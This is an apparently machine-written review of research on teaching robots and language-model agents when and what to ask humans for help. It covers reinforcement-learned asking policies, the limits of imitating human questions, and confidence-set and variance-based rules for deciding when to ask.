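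| CUR before every move | 77.9% | 30.6% | 4.1% | 12.0 |
| GOAL once, CUR before every move | 97.8% | 81.7% | 9.4% | 12.0 |
| Random timing, matched number of requests | 78.8% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 4.7 |
| Learned | 85.8% | 78.2% | 19.8% | 4.8 |
| Learned, helper ignores the type of request | 81.1% | 71.2% | 16.1% | 6.9 |
| Learned, robot always reaches subgoals | 94.3% | 95.1% | 92.6% | 6.3 |

The fixed-rule policies show that the value of each kind of help depends on the situation. Describing the robot's location at every step raised success by more than 34 points when the starting room was new, but by about 1 point when the house was new. Telling the robot it is in the living room helps little if it doesn't know what lies beyond that room.

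The policy learned these differences. It asked for GOAL once, at the first step, and for CUR less and less as the episode went on. It asked for subgoals mostly in the middle of an episode, after the robot had tried and failed to reach the main goal. These subgoal requests were about 3.5 times as frequent in new houses as for new objects in familiar houses. In new houses, asking with the learned policy raised the success rate from 3.0% to 19.8%.

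To test how much of that increase came from the timing of requests rather than the amount of help, Nguyen and colleagues built a random policy with matching limits on each type of request. It asks for GOAL first, as the learned policy does, and then picks at random among its remaining choices. To match an average of 1.7 subgoals, for example, it may ask for one subgoal in every task and a second in 70% of tasks. Both policies get almost the same number of each kind of reply, so a difference in success should reflect when they ask for CUR and SUB. The random policy reached 12.7% success in new houses. Learned asking added 16.8 points in total, of which 9.7 were available from randomly timed help and 7.1 came from better timing.

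The comparison doesn't completely isolate the timing of requests. Under all the fixed and random rules, the acting policy decides when to stop, whereas the learned policy decides for itself. The request counts are also averages over all the tests, so they don't show how requests were split between familiar and new houses. If the random policy spread its subgoals evenly across both, some of its deficit came from asking in the wrong tasks and only the rest from asking at the wrong moments within a task. Recognizing which tasks need more help is also useful, but it is a simpler skill.

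In another test, the asking policy learned with a helper who ignored the robot's request and answered a randomly chosen type of request instead. Success in new houses fell from 19.8% to 16.1%, still above the random policy. Being able to choose what to ask therefore raised success by about 4 points in new houses and 5 to 7 points in familiar ones. The effect may be this small because the robot could ask again after the wrong kind of reply, and it made about two more requests per task.

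The acting policy made a much larger difference. When it reached every subgoal, success in new houses rose to 92.6%, with the same helper and the same types of request. The ordinary robot must often have failed to reach good subgoals. The asking policy also adapted to the better robot, requesting only subgoals and never CUR or GOAL. With six subgoals on a path of 5 to 10 nodes, though, the helper is specifying almost the whole route.

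Even after a sevenfold gain, the ordinary robot still fails four out of five tasks in new houses. In familiar houses, the simple rule of asking for GOAL once and CUR before every move beat the learned policy by 12 points on tasks with new starting rooms and by 3.5 points on tasks with new objects. The rule used about seven more actions per task, which adds a penalty of only 0.07, while a failure adds at least 1 because the robot stops at least one node from the goal. So on tasks with new starting rooms, the simple rule was probably better by the paper's own measure too, which would mean the learned policy had not found the best way to ask.

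### Cheaper requests and deeper stacks

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the penalty of 0.01 for each move or request, keeping it equal for both. At 0.5, the robot learned to stop immediately and failed every task. Stopping can make sense at that level because the original policy's roughly 16 moves and requests per task would add up to a penalty of 8, while the penalty for stopping at once is at most about 10 and often less. Success rates rose as the per-action penalty fell, with the largest gains in new houses. The robot made more moves and asked for more subgoals, but its use of CUR and GOAL hardly changed. Because moves and requests always had the same penalty, these results don't show what the robot would do if a person's time were worth more than its own.

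A stack of three entries lets the robot ask for a subgoal of a subgoal. On validation tasks in new houses, success was 12.5% with no subgoals, 21.6% with one level and 33.5% with two. From new starting rooms in familiar houses, success fell from 92.2% with no subgoals to 86.9% with one level and 83.2% with two. For new objects, the robot asked too often with the second level, making 4.5 subgoal requests per task instead of 1.0 with almost no effect on success.

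Nguyen and colleagues attribute the problem to the critic, which overestimated the value of situations in which the robot asked for a subgoal. The adjusted costs may have contributed, because they give the robot an immediate bonus for a subgoal and deduct it only when the robot drops the subgoal. A critic that fails to predict the deduction will overvalue subgoals.

All these results depend on a simulated helper that knows the robot's location, the goal and the shortest path, and is always available and never wrong. In the paper's scenario, the robot shares its camera view through an app so that a person who knows the house can recognize where it is, but no person took part in the experiments. The robot also learned to make only three types of request, such as asking where it was, so it could not ask whether the door on the left leads to the kitchen.

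### In what sense the method is hierarchical

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy typically picks a subtask and a low-level policy takes several steps to complete it. *Interactive Semantic Parsing for If-Then Recipes via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent of this kind that can ask questions. The agent writes rules for IFTTT, a service that connects apps. Each rule has four components: the app that triggers it, the triggering event, the app that responds, and the response. A user might type "record to evernote" and mean that whenever she likes a tweet, the note-taking app Evernote should save a link to it.

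The high-level policy chooses which component to work on next, and a low-level policy for that component either predicts it or asks the user about it. The rewards work as in the film dialogues of Li, Miller and colleagues, with a penalty of 0.3 for each question. For each component it selects, the high-level policy receives the sum of these rewards.

The upper level of this agent's policy decides the order in which to address a rule's four components, and the lower level decides whether to ask the user about each one. A good order reduces the number of questions because one answer can settle two components. If the agent first asks about the event and the user says "If I like a tweet," it doesn't need to ask which app is involved. In simulation, the agent got all four components right for 89.4% of rules, with 2.07 questions per rule. With a fixed order, it got 88.1% right with 2.27 questions.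 An agent that asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold got 76.1% right with 3.89 questions.

Yao and colleagues also had two students play the user for the vaguest descriptions. The agent's accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 87.8% for similar descriptions in simulation. The students made typing errors and used phrases that the simulated user never used. The agent was also at a disadvantage because it could ask only one question per component. The learned order helped more with the students, adding 5.3 points over the fixed order.

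Nguyen and colleagues put the decision to ask at the upper level. Their asking policy chooses again after every move, so it never hands over a whole subtask. The method is still hierarchical because one of the asking policy's choices, DO, calls a second policy, and because a subgoal stays on the stack and guides that second policy over several moves. The helper picks the subgoals, and the asking policy decides only when to request one and when to drop it.

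### Embodied agents that ask in words

Later embodied agents, which act through a real or simulated body, moved from fixed requests toward questions in words. One of them, Embodied Learning-By-Asking, learns when and what to ask during household tasks such as making coffee, according to *A Survey on Improving Human Robot Collaboration through Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025). It performed better than agents that could not ask.

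*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) combines acting and asking in a single policy. Its simulated robot has to fetch one particular object, such as a green cup, when the instruction mentions only "the cup" and the house has several. At each step, a small model takes in images and text and writes out either a question or one of 116 skills, such as picking up an object or going to a table. The skills always work, which avoids the weakness that limited Nguyen and colleagues' robot, so the model only has to choose what to do and what to ask.

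The robot gets a reward of 10 for completing the task, 2.5 for each subgoal, and up to 1 in total for useful questions. It loses 0.01 at each step and 0.05 for each question beyond the minimum that the task requires. The language model Llama 3 is used to identify the useful questions. It is given a full description of the scene, including the right object, and lists every efficient sequence of questions that would identify that object. Llama 3 does this before training because calling it throughout 50 million training steps would be slow.

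The trained robot succeeded in 89.8% of tasks in new scenes and 65.2% of tasks that needed more questions than any in training, such as telling apart four similar objects after practicing with two. The same model trained with supervised fine-tuning to reproduce about 40,000 successful examples scored 48.2% and 34.1%. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 25.2% in new scenes when it used camera images and had no training on the task. With a complete and correct written description of the scene and a few worked examples, it scored 96.2%. GPT-4o could work out which cup the user wanted from this information, so much of the difficulty lay in exploring the house and seeing what was there.

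The reward for useful questions was essential. A robot rewarded only for completing the task never succeeded. With rewards for the task and its subgoals but none for questions, it succeeded 34.9% of the time in new scenes, slightly less than the 37.3% it would get by choosing a matching object at random. Without a reward for questions, the robot earns nothing for a good one until it has asked any others it needs and picked up the right object, and it rarely completes that whole sequence by trial and error.

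The robot also asked too many questions, 2.6 times the minimum number in new scenes. This is unsurprising given the reward. An unnecessary question lowers the reward by 0.06, including the penalty for the step it takes, while success adds 10, so asking raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. When Ramrakhya and colleagues allowed more questions without a penalty, the robot asked more and succeeded more often. It could ask only yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size.

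In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a household robot that works over several days with the same simulated person or with different ones. Each hour, the robot infers what the person intends and then which task would help, and it can ask a question at either stage. It stores the answers in memory, so a question on Monday can make one on Tuesday unnecessary. The costs that Nguyen and colleagues used cover only a single episode, so they would not include this benefit. Reinforcement learning and a supervised learning method that treats asking as deferring to a person both gave high accuracy with relatively few questions. A model prompted with a few examples was also accurate, but it asked the most questions.

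To compare these policies, He and colleagues divided accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. By this measure, a robot that is right 90% of the time and asks one question at every step scores the same as a robot that asks nothing and is right 45% of the time. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the second robot's mistakes do.

### Tests with real operators and newer models

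Most of these agents have helpers whose answers are always useful. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption but returns to a single generic request, so the robot learns only when to ask. The robot explores unfamiliar terrain while an operator supervises it remotely. When it sends an alert, the operator can place a waypoint for it to follow, which may or may not help. The policy learned from 134 recorded episodes in simulation, with simulated operators based on data from 27 people. The network learned to estimate the long-run reward of alerting and of carrying on, and to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and after help.

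Those two predictions mattered as much as the reinforcement learning. With simulated expert operators, the full method explored 232 square meters, compared with 220 when trained without the predictions. A simpler learner that considered only the immediate reward explored 224. A fixed rule that sent an alert when the robot slowed down or stopped covering new ground explored 199.

The reward could give the robot credit for help it did not need, because an alert followed by help and any progress earns at least 6, while progress without an alert earns 1. To check whether the help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without it. The robot explored 7.7 square meters more with help.

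They then tested the policy on a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, with 20 participants who also had to check the robot's identifications of objects. In ten-minute sessions, the learned policy sent 10.7 alerts on average, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rule, and the robot explored 678 square meters instead of 596. Participants also reported a lower workload, but they did not rate the learned alerts as significantly more useful, and their trust in the robot did not differ significantly. Most of them were novices, so the results may not apply to experienced operators.

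By October 2026, a general-purpose model could ask for directions effectively with no special training. In *Ask to Evolve*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tools for moving through simulated buildings, storing memories and questioning a guide. On 100 tasks that required following route instructions, the model succeeded 86% of the time without questions or memories of earlier visits, and 100% of the time when it could ask. When it repeated the tasks with memories of its first visits but could not ask, it again succeeded every time and took more direct routes.

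These tasks are easier than finding one exact mug because the instructions describe the route and stopping within three meters counts as success. The results are still consistent with the 92.6% that Nguyen and colleagues reported for a robot that always reaches its subgoals, because directions help an agent much more when it can follow them. The guide was a second copy of GPT-6 Astra with access to the robot's position, the target and the shortest route, so it was as well informed as the helper in the earlier work.

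Sheng and colleagues did not compare the model's questions with the same number of questions asked at random moments, so their results don't show how well the model chooses when to ask. On a benchmark where the agent is told only the type of object to find, their agent succeeded 99% of the time with 3.2 questions per task, while an earlier system, GG-Nav, succeeded 42% of the time with 3.0. Because the two systems asked about the same number of questions, the improvement must come from better questions, better answers or better use of the answers, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

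## Why copying human questions is not enough

The simplest way to teach an agent to ask questions is to fine-tune it on recorded conversations, so that it asks what people asked. Nguyen and colleagues describe imitation as the dominant approach for agents that compose their own questions. They accept that it sometimes works, but decided against it because a question that helps a person may not help a robot.

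### The argument against imitation

Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether a question is useful depends on what the asker does not know and what the asker will do next.
2. People and agents lack different things.
3. People asked the recorded questions to fill their own gaps.
4. An agent that copies those questions therefore learns what human questions sound like, but not what it needs to know itself.

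People are so good at recognizing objects that they rarely ask, "What objects are next to me?" A robot with poor vision in an unfamiliar house may need that answer to work out where it is, but it would find almost no examples of the question in human conversations.

A little notation shows where the problem arises. Let x be everything the recording contains, such as the conversation so far and a picture of the room, and let k be what the person knew. The person's question q depended on both, but the agent has only x to learn from. Perfect imitation gives it

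p(q | x) = Σ p(k | x) p(q | x, k), with the sum over everything people in that situation might have known.

The formula does not include the agent's own knowledge. Suppose 95 of 100 people who stand beside the couch recognize the living room and walk on, while 5 ask where they are. An agent that copies them perfectly asks 5% of the time, however well its camera works. If it always takes the most probable choice, it never asks. It carries on wherever people knew enough to carry on, even if it does not. Giving the network a measure of its own uncertainty would help only to the extent that the same situations confuse both people and the agent.

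Nguyen and colleagues did not train a robot on human questions for comparison, so support for the argument has to come from elsewhere.

### Evidence from a guessing game and a help forum

The first step follows because a question's value depends on what the asker believes and what actions they can take. Whether the second step holds depends on the agent. It clearly holds in the guessing game *GuessWhat?!* (2016), where two people look at the same picture. One knows which object is the target, and the other asks yes-or-no questions to find it. People succeeded in 84.4% of games.

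Strub, de Vries and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, used about 155,000 of these conversations to train three networks, one to ask questions, one to answer them and one to make the final guess. The answering network, which simulates the helper, receives the target's type and position but not the picture. The guessing network also represents each object by its type and position. A person choosing between two snowboards may well ask, "Is it the red one?" That question is of little use to this agent, because neither the helper nor the guessing network has information about color. The guessing network chose the wrong object in 36.2% of its test conversations, while people failed in 15.6% of games.

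The network that had learned to ask by copying people reached 45.0% of the human success rate on new pictures when it sampled questions from its learned probabilities, and 53.0% when it searched for the most probable question. Strub and colleagues then trained it further with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final guess and 0 otherwise, and it reached 62.0%.

The copying network's mistakes fit the argument. In one game it asked whether the object was a ball, was told no, and asked the same thing three more times. People often ask "Is it a ball?", but the question is useless once it has been answered. After reinforcement learning, the network mostly asked about object types and positions in the picture, which the simulated helper could answer. It also learned to stop after about four questions, although asking carried no penalty.

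Some of this improvement may have other causes. Copying trains the network to predict one question at a time, so the network never learns which series of questions leads to the target. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole series, and would probably have helped even if the network had the same gaps in knowledge as a person. This training also fitted the questions to the particular helper and guesser that Strub and colleagues used in the test.

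The third step, that people's questions served their own needs, is only partly true. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, Rao and Daumé (2018) collected 77,097 posts asking for help with computers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each post had a clarifying question from a reader and the poster's answer. The reader who wants to solve the problem is in the agent's position, and the poster is the helper.

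Rao and Daumé then hired ten system administration experts to judge 500 of the posts, with two experts per post. Each expert chose the best of ten questions, which were the recorded question and nine from similar posts. At least one expert picked the recorded question for 72% of posts, and both did for 20%, so an expert picked it 46% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. Both experts considered it acceptable for 76% of posts. Questions that were useful to one person were often good questions for other people with similar training.

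The experts seldom agreed on the best question, with an agreement score of 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This may mean that even people with similar expertise need different information, but most posts also had several acceptable questions, so the choice may not have mattered much.

Some recorded questions did not ask for missing information. About 7% were suggestions phrased as questions, such as "have you considered installing X?", and Rao and Daumé wrote rules to remove them. Others, such as "are you seriously asking this question?", stayed in the data, and a network trained to copy human questions treats them like any other example.

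### What copying has in its favor

People and agents often lack the same information, especially about what the user wants. Neither a person nor a robot can know whether the owner means the old rice cooker or the new one unless she tells them. In Rao and Daumé's main example, someone asks for help with settings on Ubuntu, an operating system, without giving the version, which anyone trying to solve the problem may need to know. Human conversations are a good record of what users tend to leave out, so Nguyen and colleagues' argument is much weaker for questions about the user's wishes than for questions about the robot's surroundings. It has also become somewhat weaker as machine vision has improved.

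Even when an agent lacks the same information as a human helper, it may not need to ask the same question. An agent that can run commands on the user's computer can look up the Ubuntu version itself. If it has learned from forum volunteers, who have no such access, it may interrupt the user to ask.

Human questions tend to be easy to answer. Rao and Daumé contrast "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" with a question that asks whether someone is running one exact version on one exact type of processor. The answer to the second question is probably "no", which would rule out only that combination. Their data includes only questions that the person who wrote the post appears to have answered, so a network that copies them learns only from questions that got a response.

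Reinforcement learning with a simulated helper has no such safeguard. The reward for Strub and colleagues' network did not require that a person could understand its questions. The network produced the question "is it on on far right?", which a person could probably still understand, and the number of different words it used fell from 2,893 to 1,194.

Copying can also make reinforcement learning possible. Strub and colleagues' network chose from about 4,900 words and could use up to 12 in a question, which allows about 10⁴⁴ sequences. If it had started by picking words at random, it would almost never have produced a sensible question to reinforce, so Strub and colleagues first trained it to copy people. Nguyen and colleagues could skip this stage because their robot had only five choices at each step. Following their own argument therefore had little downside for them, but an agent that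 writes its own questions needs some source from which to learn the language.

Starting from human questions also limits which questions the agent can learn later, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only those it already sometimes asks. If nobody in the recordings asks which objects are nearby, the agent may never try that question and so never learn that it helps.

The last argument for imitation is that it needs less data, but the proofs of this do not apply to an archive of human conversations. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that imitating a teacher with full information takes fewer examples than learning from rewards. Such a teacher can say what the agent should do in any situation the agent gets into, while an archive covers only the situations that people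 got into.

### Other things an agent can imitate

The argument is about copying people's questions, and an agent can learn by imitation from other examples. Rao and Daumé moved a short way from plain copying. Their system finds the ten posts most similar to a new one, collects the questions that readers asked there, and ranks them by

score of q = Σ P(a | post, q) U(post + a), with the sum over possible answers a.

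P is the probability of each answer, and U is an estimate of how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula resembles the value of a question, except that it does not subtract the value of the post as it stands. That value is the same for every question, so leaving it out does not affect the ranking. More importantly, the formula does not include the actions the agent could take with the answer. A ranking also always puts some question first, so it cannot show when the agent should ask nothing.

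Rao and Daumé trained U to give a high value to the answer the poster gave and a low value to answers from similar posts, so a question counts as useful if it resembles what people asked and answered before. The system doesn't have to copy the most common question, but the method still relies on the assumption that an agent needs what people needed. For 27.7% of posts, the system's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a network with the same information but without the formula, and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the recorded question from the list, the differences between their neural networks were no longer statistically significant.

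Using a teacher that can detect when the agent will fail is a bigger departure from copying human questions. Nguyen, Dey and colleagues built such a teacher for a simulated robot that searches for objects, such as a towel in the kitchen. The robot can ask an advisor for its next few moves and gets a reply such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left." During training, the teacher, a program with a full map, marks when the robot should ask. For example, the robot should ask when it has strayed too far from the shortest path, assigns nearly equal probability to its possible moves, has stayed in one place for several steps, or has reached the goal but is about to walk on.

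The robot learned to imitate this program almost perfectly. In new houses, it succeeded 34.5% of the time if it chose when to ask, 35.0% if the program chose, 25.1% if it asked at random moments, and 6.4% if it never asked.

*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) improved the teacher by letting it wait until the robot had finished. Whether a robot is lost depends on what it would do next without help, and a teacher that can see the whole attempt can check this. The teacher marks a step as one where the robot should have asked for help if the robot never got closer to its target afterwards, or if it was both unsure of its next move and wrong about it. It doesn't mark the step if the robot had already asked in that place.

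In this task, simulated helpers stood at scattered points, knew only certain routes, and described them in sentences that people had written. In new houses, the robot that learned when to ask succeeded 45.4% of the time and made 4.4 requests per task. A robot that asked after every five steps succeeded 33.6% of the time with 7.1 requests, and one that never asked succeeded 8.1% of the time. In familiar houses, the two robots that asked for help each succeeded about 87% of the time, but the one that learned when to ask made fewer requests.

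The second and third steps of the argument don't apply to these teachers. Their labels depend on the robot's own position, uncertainty and mistakes, so it doesn't matter that a person would have failed elsewhere. The fourth step then no longer follows, at least for timing, because a robot can learn about its own needs by imitation if the examples reflect them.

The method also has limits. Both robots could make only one kind of request, so they learned nothing about what to ask. The teacher needs a complete map and the target's location, which are available in a simulator but seldom in a real house. Nguyen and Daumé found that a robot that navigates its training houses well provides few examples of when to ask, so it may ask too little in new ones. In one comparison, a robot that was worse at navigating familiar houses did slightly better in unfamiliar ones, apparently because it had been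 lost more often in training.

An agent can also imitate itself. According to *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), STaR-GATE (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model on its own clarifying conversations, keeping only those that led to a good result. This avoids the second and third steps too, because the questions in the training set worked for the model that asked them. The method can teach the model what to ask as well as when to ask.

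The method is close to reinforcement learning. The simplest form of reinforcement learning multiplies each update by the reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, as in the guessing game, failed conversations have no effect and successful ones become more likely. Fine-tuning on fresh successful conversations makes the same update. With either method, the model can learn from a question only after coming up with it. Li, Wu and Meng also point out that selecting whole conversations does not identify which question helped, so the model copies a pointless question if the conversation ended well anyway.

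The last option is to learn from people's ratings of replies. Usually, people compare two replies, and training makes the agent more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The rater judges the agent's own reply, so the agent is not limited to questions that people asked for their own purposes. But a rater who considers only the next message may prefer a confident answer over a question, because the benefit of the question comes later. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) address this in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* by simulating the turns that follow each reply and basing the preference label on them. If the agent itself uses the simulated answer, the label reflects what the agent can do with it, but if a stronger model does, the label may favor questions that help only the stronger model.

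### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

Two studies from 2026 compared supervised fine-tuning alone with reinforcement learning as ways to teach language models to ask questions. Reinforcement learning gave better results in both.

Li, Wu and Meng fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, on about 1,300 clarifying conversations. They tested both on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. For example, one question asks for the amount of an operating loss without saying which of the two years in the table it means. About 16% of the training questions are similarly ambiguous.

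Neither fine-tuned model ever asked for clarification, even on ambiguous questions. Fine-tuning did improve the larger model's answers, which scored 0.58 for overlap with the correct answer, compared with 0.31 for the original model when it answered directly. When a prompt let the original model choose whether to ask, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones, so it asked often but was poor at judging when to ask.

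The models that scored zero may still have learned something about asking. An agent that gives asking a small probability can appear never to ask, like the imitator beside the couch. Reinforcement learning that started from the larger fine-tuned model produced a model that asked, which suggests that the fine-tuned model still asked occasionally when it sampled its replies at random. This fits the view that imitation can provide a starting point, even though it did not produce a usable asking policy here.

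*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) reports almost the opposite result for a 7-billion-parameter version of the same model. Its benchmark, AskBench, takes exam-style questions and removes details that the answer depends on. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and sudden chest pain becomes a question about "a patient" with chest pain. A simulated helper supplies the missing details if the model asks for them.

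| Measure | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to incomplete questions | 33.2% | 42.5% |
| Obtained every missing detail before answering | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| Asked a needless question after that | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Mathematics (Math500) | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 65.3% | 71.0% |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.6% | 56.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-d) | 30.9% | 27.4% |
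| Health conversations (HealthBench) | 52.6% | 24.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught this model to ask questions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method generalizes poorly, but their main evidence is that the model's HealthBench score fell by more than half, and its results on three of the other four general tests improved. On HealthBench, the model may have asked for more details where the graders wanted advice, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

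Most PACIFIC questions are clear, so a model has to pick out the few that need clarification. But every question in this part of AskBench has something missing, so a model can do well by always asking first. Better results on AskBench are therefore weak evidence that imitation teaches a model when to ask.

Li, Wu and Meng selected and prepared their conversations for training, and Zhao and colleagues had a language model write theirs, so neither study tests what happens when an agent copies questions that people asked spontaneously. The results are evidence about imitation in general, and the guessing game remains the closest thing to a test of the original argument.

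The AskBench conversations have a version of the same flaw, though. The language model that wrote the follow-up questions had a list of the details still missing. The model that learned from them had no such list, so it could copy the questions but not the reasons for asking them or stopping. That may be why it so often kept asking after it had everything it needed.

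## Deciding when to ask

An agent can ask for help when it is uncertain, when it is likely to fail, or when help would change the result. These conditions often occur together. For example, a robot that is unsure where the rice cooker is may well fail to find it, and its owner can usually tell the robot where to look.

A robot may be uncertain or likely to fail even when asking won't help. Suppose the robot considers the kitchen and the pantry equally likely, but a friend put the cooker away and the owner knows no more than the robot does. An uncertainty rule makes the robot ask her, which gains it nothing. Now suppose the robot knows the cooker is in the pantry, but the pantry is locked and the key is lost. The robot has no doubts but is sure to fail, so a failure rule makes it ask for help that the owner can't give.

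A benefit rule avoids both mistakes by having the agent ask when the expected improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking. The agent estimates the value of a question at every step, so the rule fails only if these estimates are wrong. They are hard to make because the agent has to predict what will happen with and without help. For example, if the robot learned how useful answers are from its owner, it will ask too often when the person at home is a guest who has never seen the kitchen.

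*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) shows how unstable such estimates can be. To measure the benefit of intervening in a tool-using agent's work, it copies the agent's situation, forces each permitted intervention in turn, and lets the agent continue to the end. Over three repetitions, the best choice changed in 345 of 725 situations. Intervening continuously based on labels from this procedure lowered the agent's score. The score rose only with an extra rule that returned control to the agent after three repeated choices.

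Language models seem to roughly follow the uncertainty rule. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models consult an expert in exchange for a score penalty. All seven still asked when the penalty was so large that answering alone would score better whatever the expert said. They asked more when they were less confident, but they responded poorly to penalties, and five of them asked more at every level of confidence when the penalty for waiting for the expert increased. On the tenth of questions where Qwen3-32B was most confident, it asked 84% of the time at a low waiting penalty, while comparing expected scores would have led any of the models to ask at most 5% of the time. By contrast, *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes a model of conversation in which uncertainty leads to a question mainly when a mistake would have serious consequences.

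### Confidence sets

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, gave the uncertainty rule a statistical guarantee. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and reads the probability the model assigns to each.

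These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for this with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to decide how many options to keep. It needs N example scenarios in which someone has marked the right option, and an error rate ε that the user will accept.

1. For each example, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
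3. In a new scenario, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. If exactly one option remains, carry it out. Otherwise, ask the person to choose.

With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. A robot that gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.3 keeps both options, so it asks which one to use.

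If the new scenario comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. This guarantees that the right option stays in the set at least 341/401 of the time, or about 85%. (Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more cautiously, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the particular examples they collected.) The guarantee holds however poor the model's probabilities are, because with a worse model KnowNo produces larger sets and asks for help more often. With GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the last two options in the list, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help in 86% of kitchen scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM-2L.

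On a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo with PaLM-2L chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when the robot never asked. A simpler method, which adds options until their total probability passes a threshold, had to ask in 81% of scenarios to do as well. The robot completed only 76% of the tasks, below the 85% target, because it could not always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out a correct plan, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot's surroundings do not change. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains a robot's help requests directly and compares its method with conformal ones, notes that the conformal guarantee formally holds only when the calibration and test data come from the same distribution. Moving the objects or adding unfamiliar ones breaks that condition.

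An average error rate is also a crude target because putting an apple in the wrong bin counts as much as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. A robot can therefore meet its 15% target while making the most serious errors.

Later methods keep the confidence set and change what goes into it. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that more sets contain a single option, which reduces the number of requests. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists other work that separates ambiguity from difficulty as causes of a planner's uncertainty. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a robot arm. Its system samples ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and has a model choose among descriptions of those results or pick "none of the above". If the confidence set contains several results, the robot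 asks what the user wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot can't do the task, and it asks a person to take the controls and correct the movement.

The confidence set contains results rather than movements, so a robot that is unsure how to grasp a cup doesn't need to ask for help as long as every grasp works. A common alternative trains several copies of the robot's policy and calls for help when they disagree. In a task where the robot placed a cup in a bin, the person had to intervene in 16% of steps with that method and 6% with the confidence set. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 26% and 5%.

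### Variance of the return

A failure rule needs an estimate of how the task will end. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses the variance of the return, which is the total reward from the current step to the end. Its agent, HULA, asks for help when the variance reaches a threshold. A high variance means the agent could do very well or very badly if it acts alone.

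The agent learns the average return Q in the usual way, and it also learns M, the average of R². If an action a in state s earns a reward r and leads to state s′, where the agent will take action a′, the return is r + γR′. R′ is the return from the next step, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. Squaring this sum gives the value toward which training moves M(s, a):

r² + 2γ r Q(s′, a′) + γ² M(s′, a′).

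The variance is then M − Q². Suppose the robot is about to search a room and will earn 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. Then Q is 7, M is 70 and the variance is 70 − 49 = 21. One step earlier, if that step has a cost of 1 and there is no discount, Q is 6, M is 1 − 14 + 70 = 57, and the variance is again 21. This is as it should be, since a certain cost adds no uncertainty. (The formula printed in the paper omits the r in the middle term, which would give 49.)

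HULA learns all this from its own attempts, so it needs no helper during training. Singi and colleagues compared it with an agent that treated calling an expert as another action with a penalty and made about 70,000 calls during training. In a grid with traps, the two did about equally well for the same number of calls. In a maze where the agent could see only the squares around it, HULA did better when it could make between two and eight calls.

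On a map with a dangerous shortcut, HULA did worse than the agent that had trained with the expert. That agent headed for the shortcut because it had learned that it could get help there. HULA had learned to act as if it would always be alone, so it took the long way around. An agent that gets its asking rule only after it has learned how to act can therefore miss plans that make sense only with help.

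Variance is also an imperfect sign of failure. In the room search example, a success probability of p gives a variance of 100p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and falls to zero when failure is certain. So a robot that uses variance to decide when to ask would never ask for a fact if lacking it made the robot fail every time.

The grids with traps and shortcuts also suited the rule because the expert's moves always went in the intended direction, while the agent's did so only 45% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. The agent could already learn the best move for each square, so advice alone would not have helped. The expert helped by removing the randomness from the moves, which the owner of a household robot can't do.

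### When the expert is absent during training

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such rules work in general. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), covers 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and tasks for a robot arm. At each step, the agent either acts itself or lets an expert act for it. The agent meets the expert only in the final test, where the tasks also differ from those in training.

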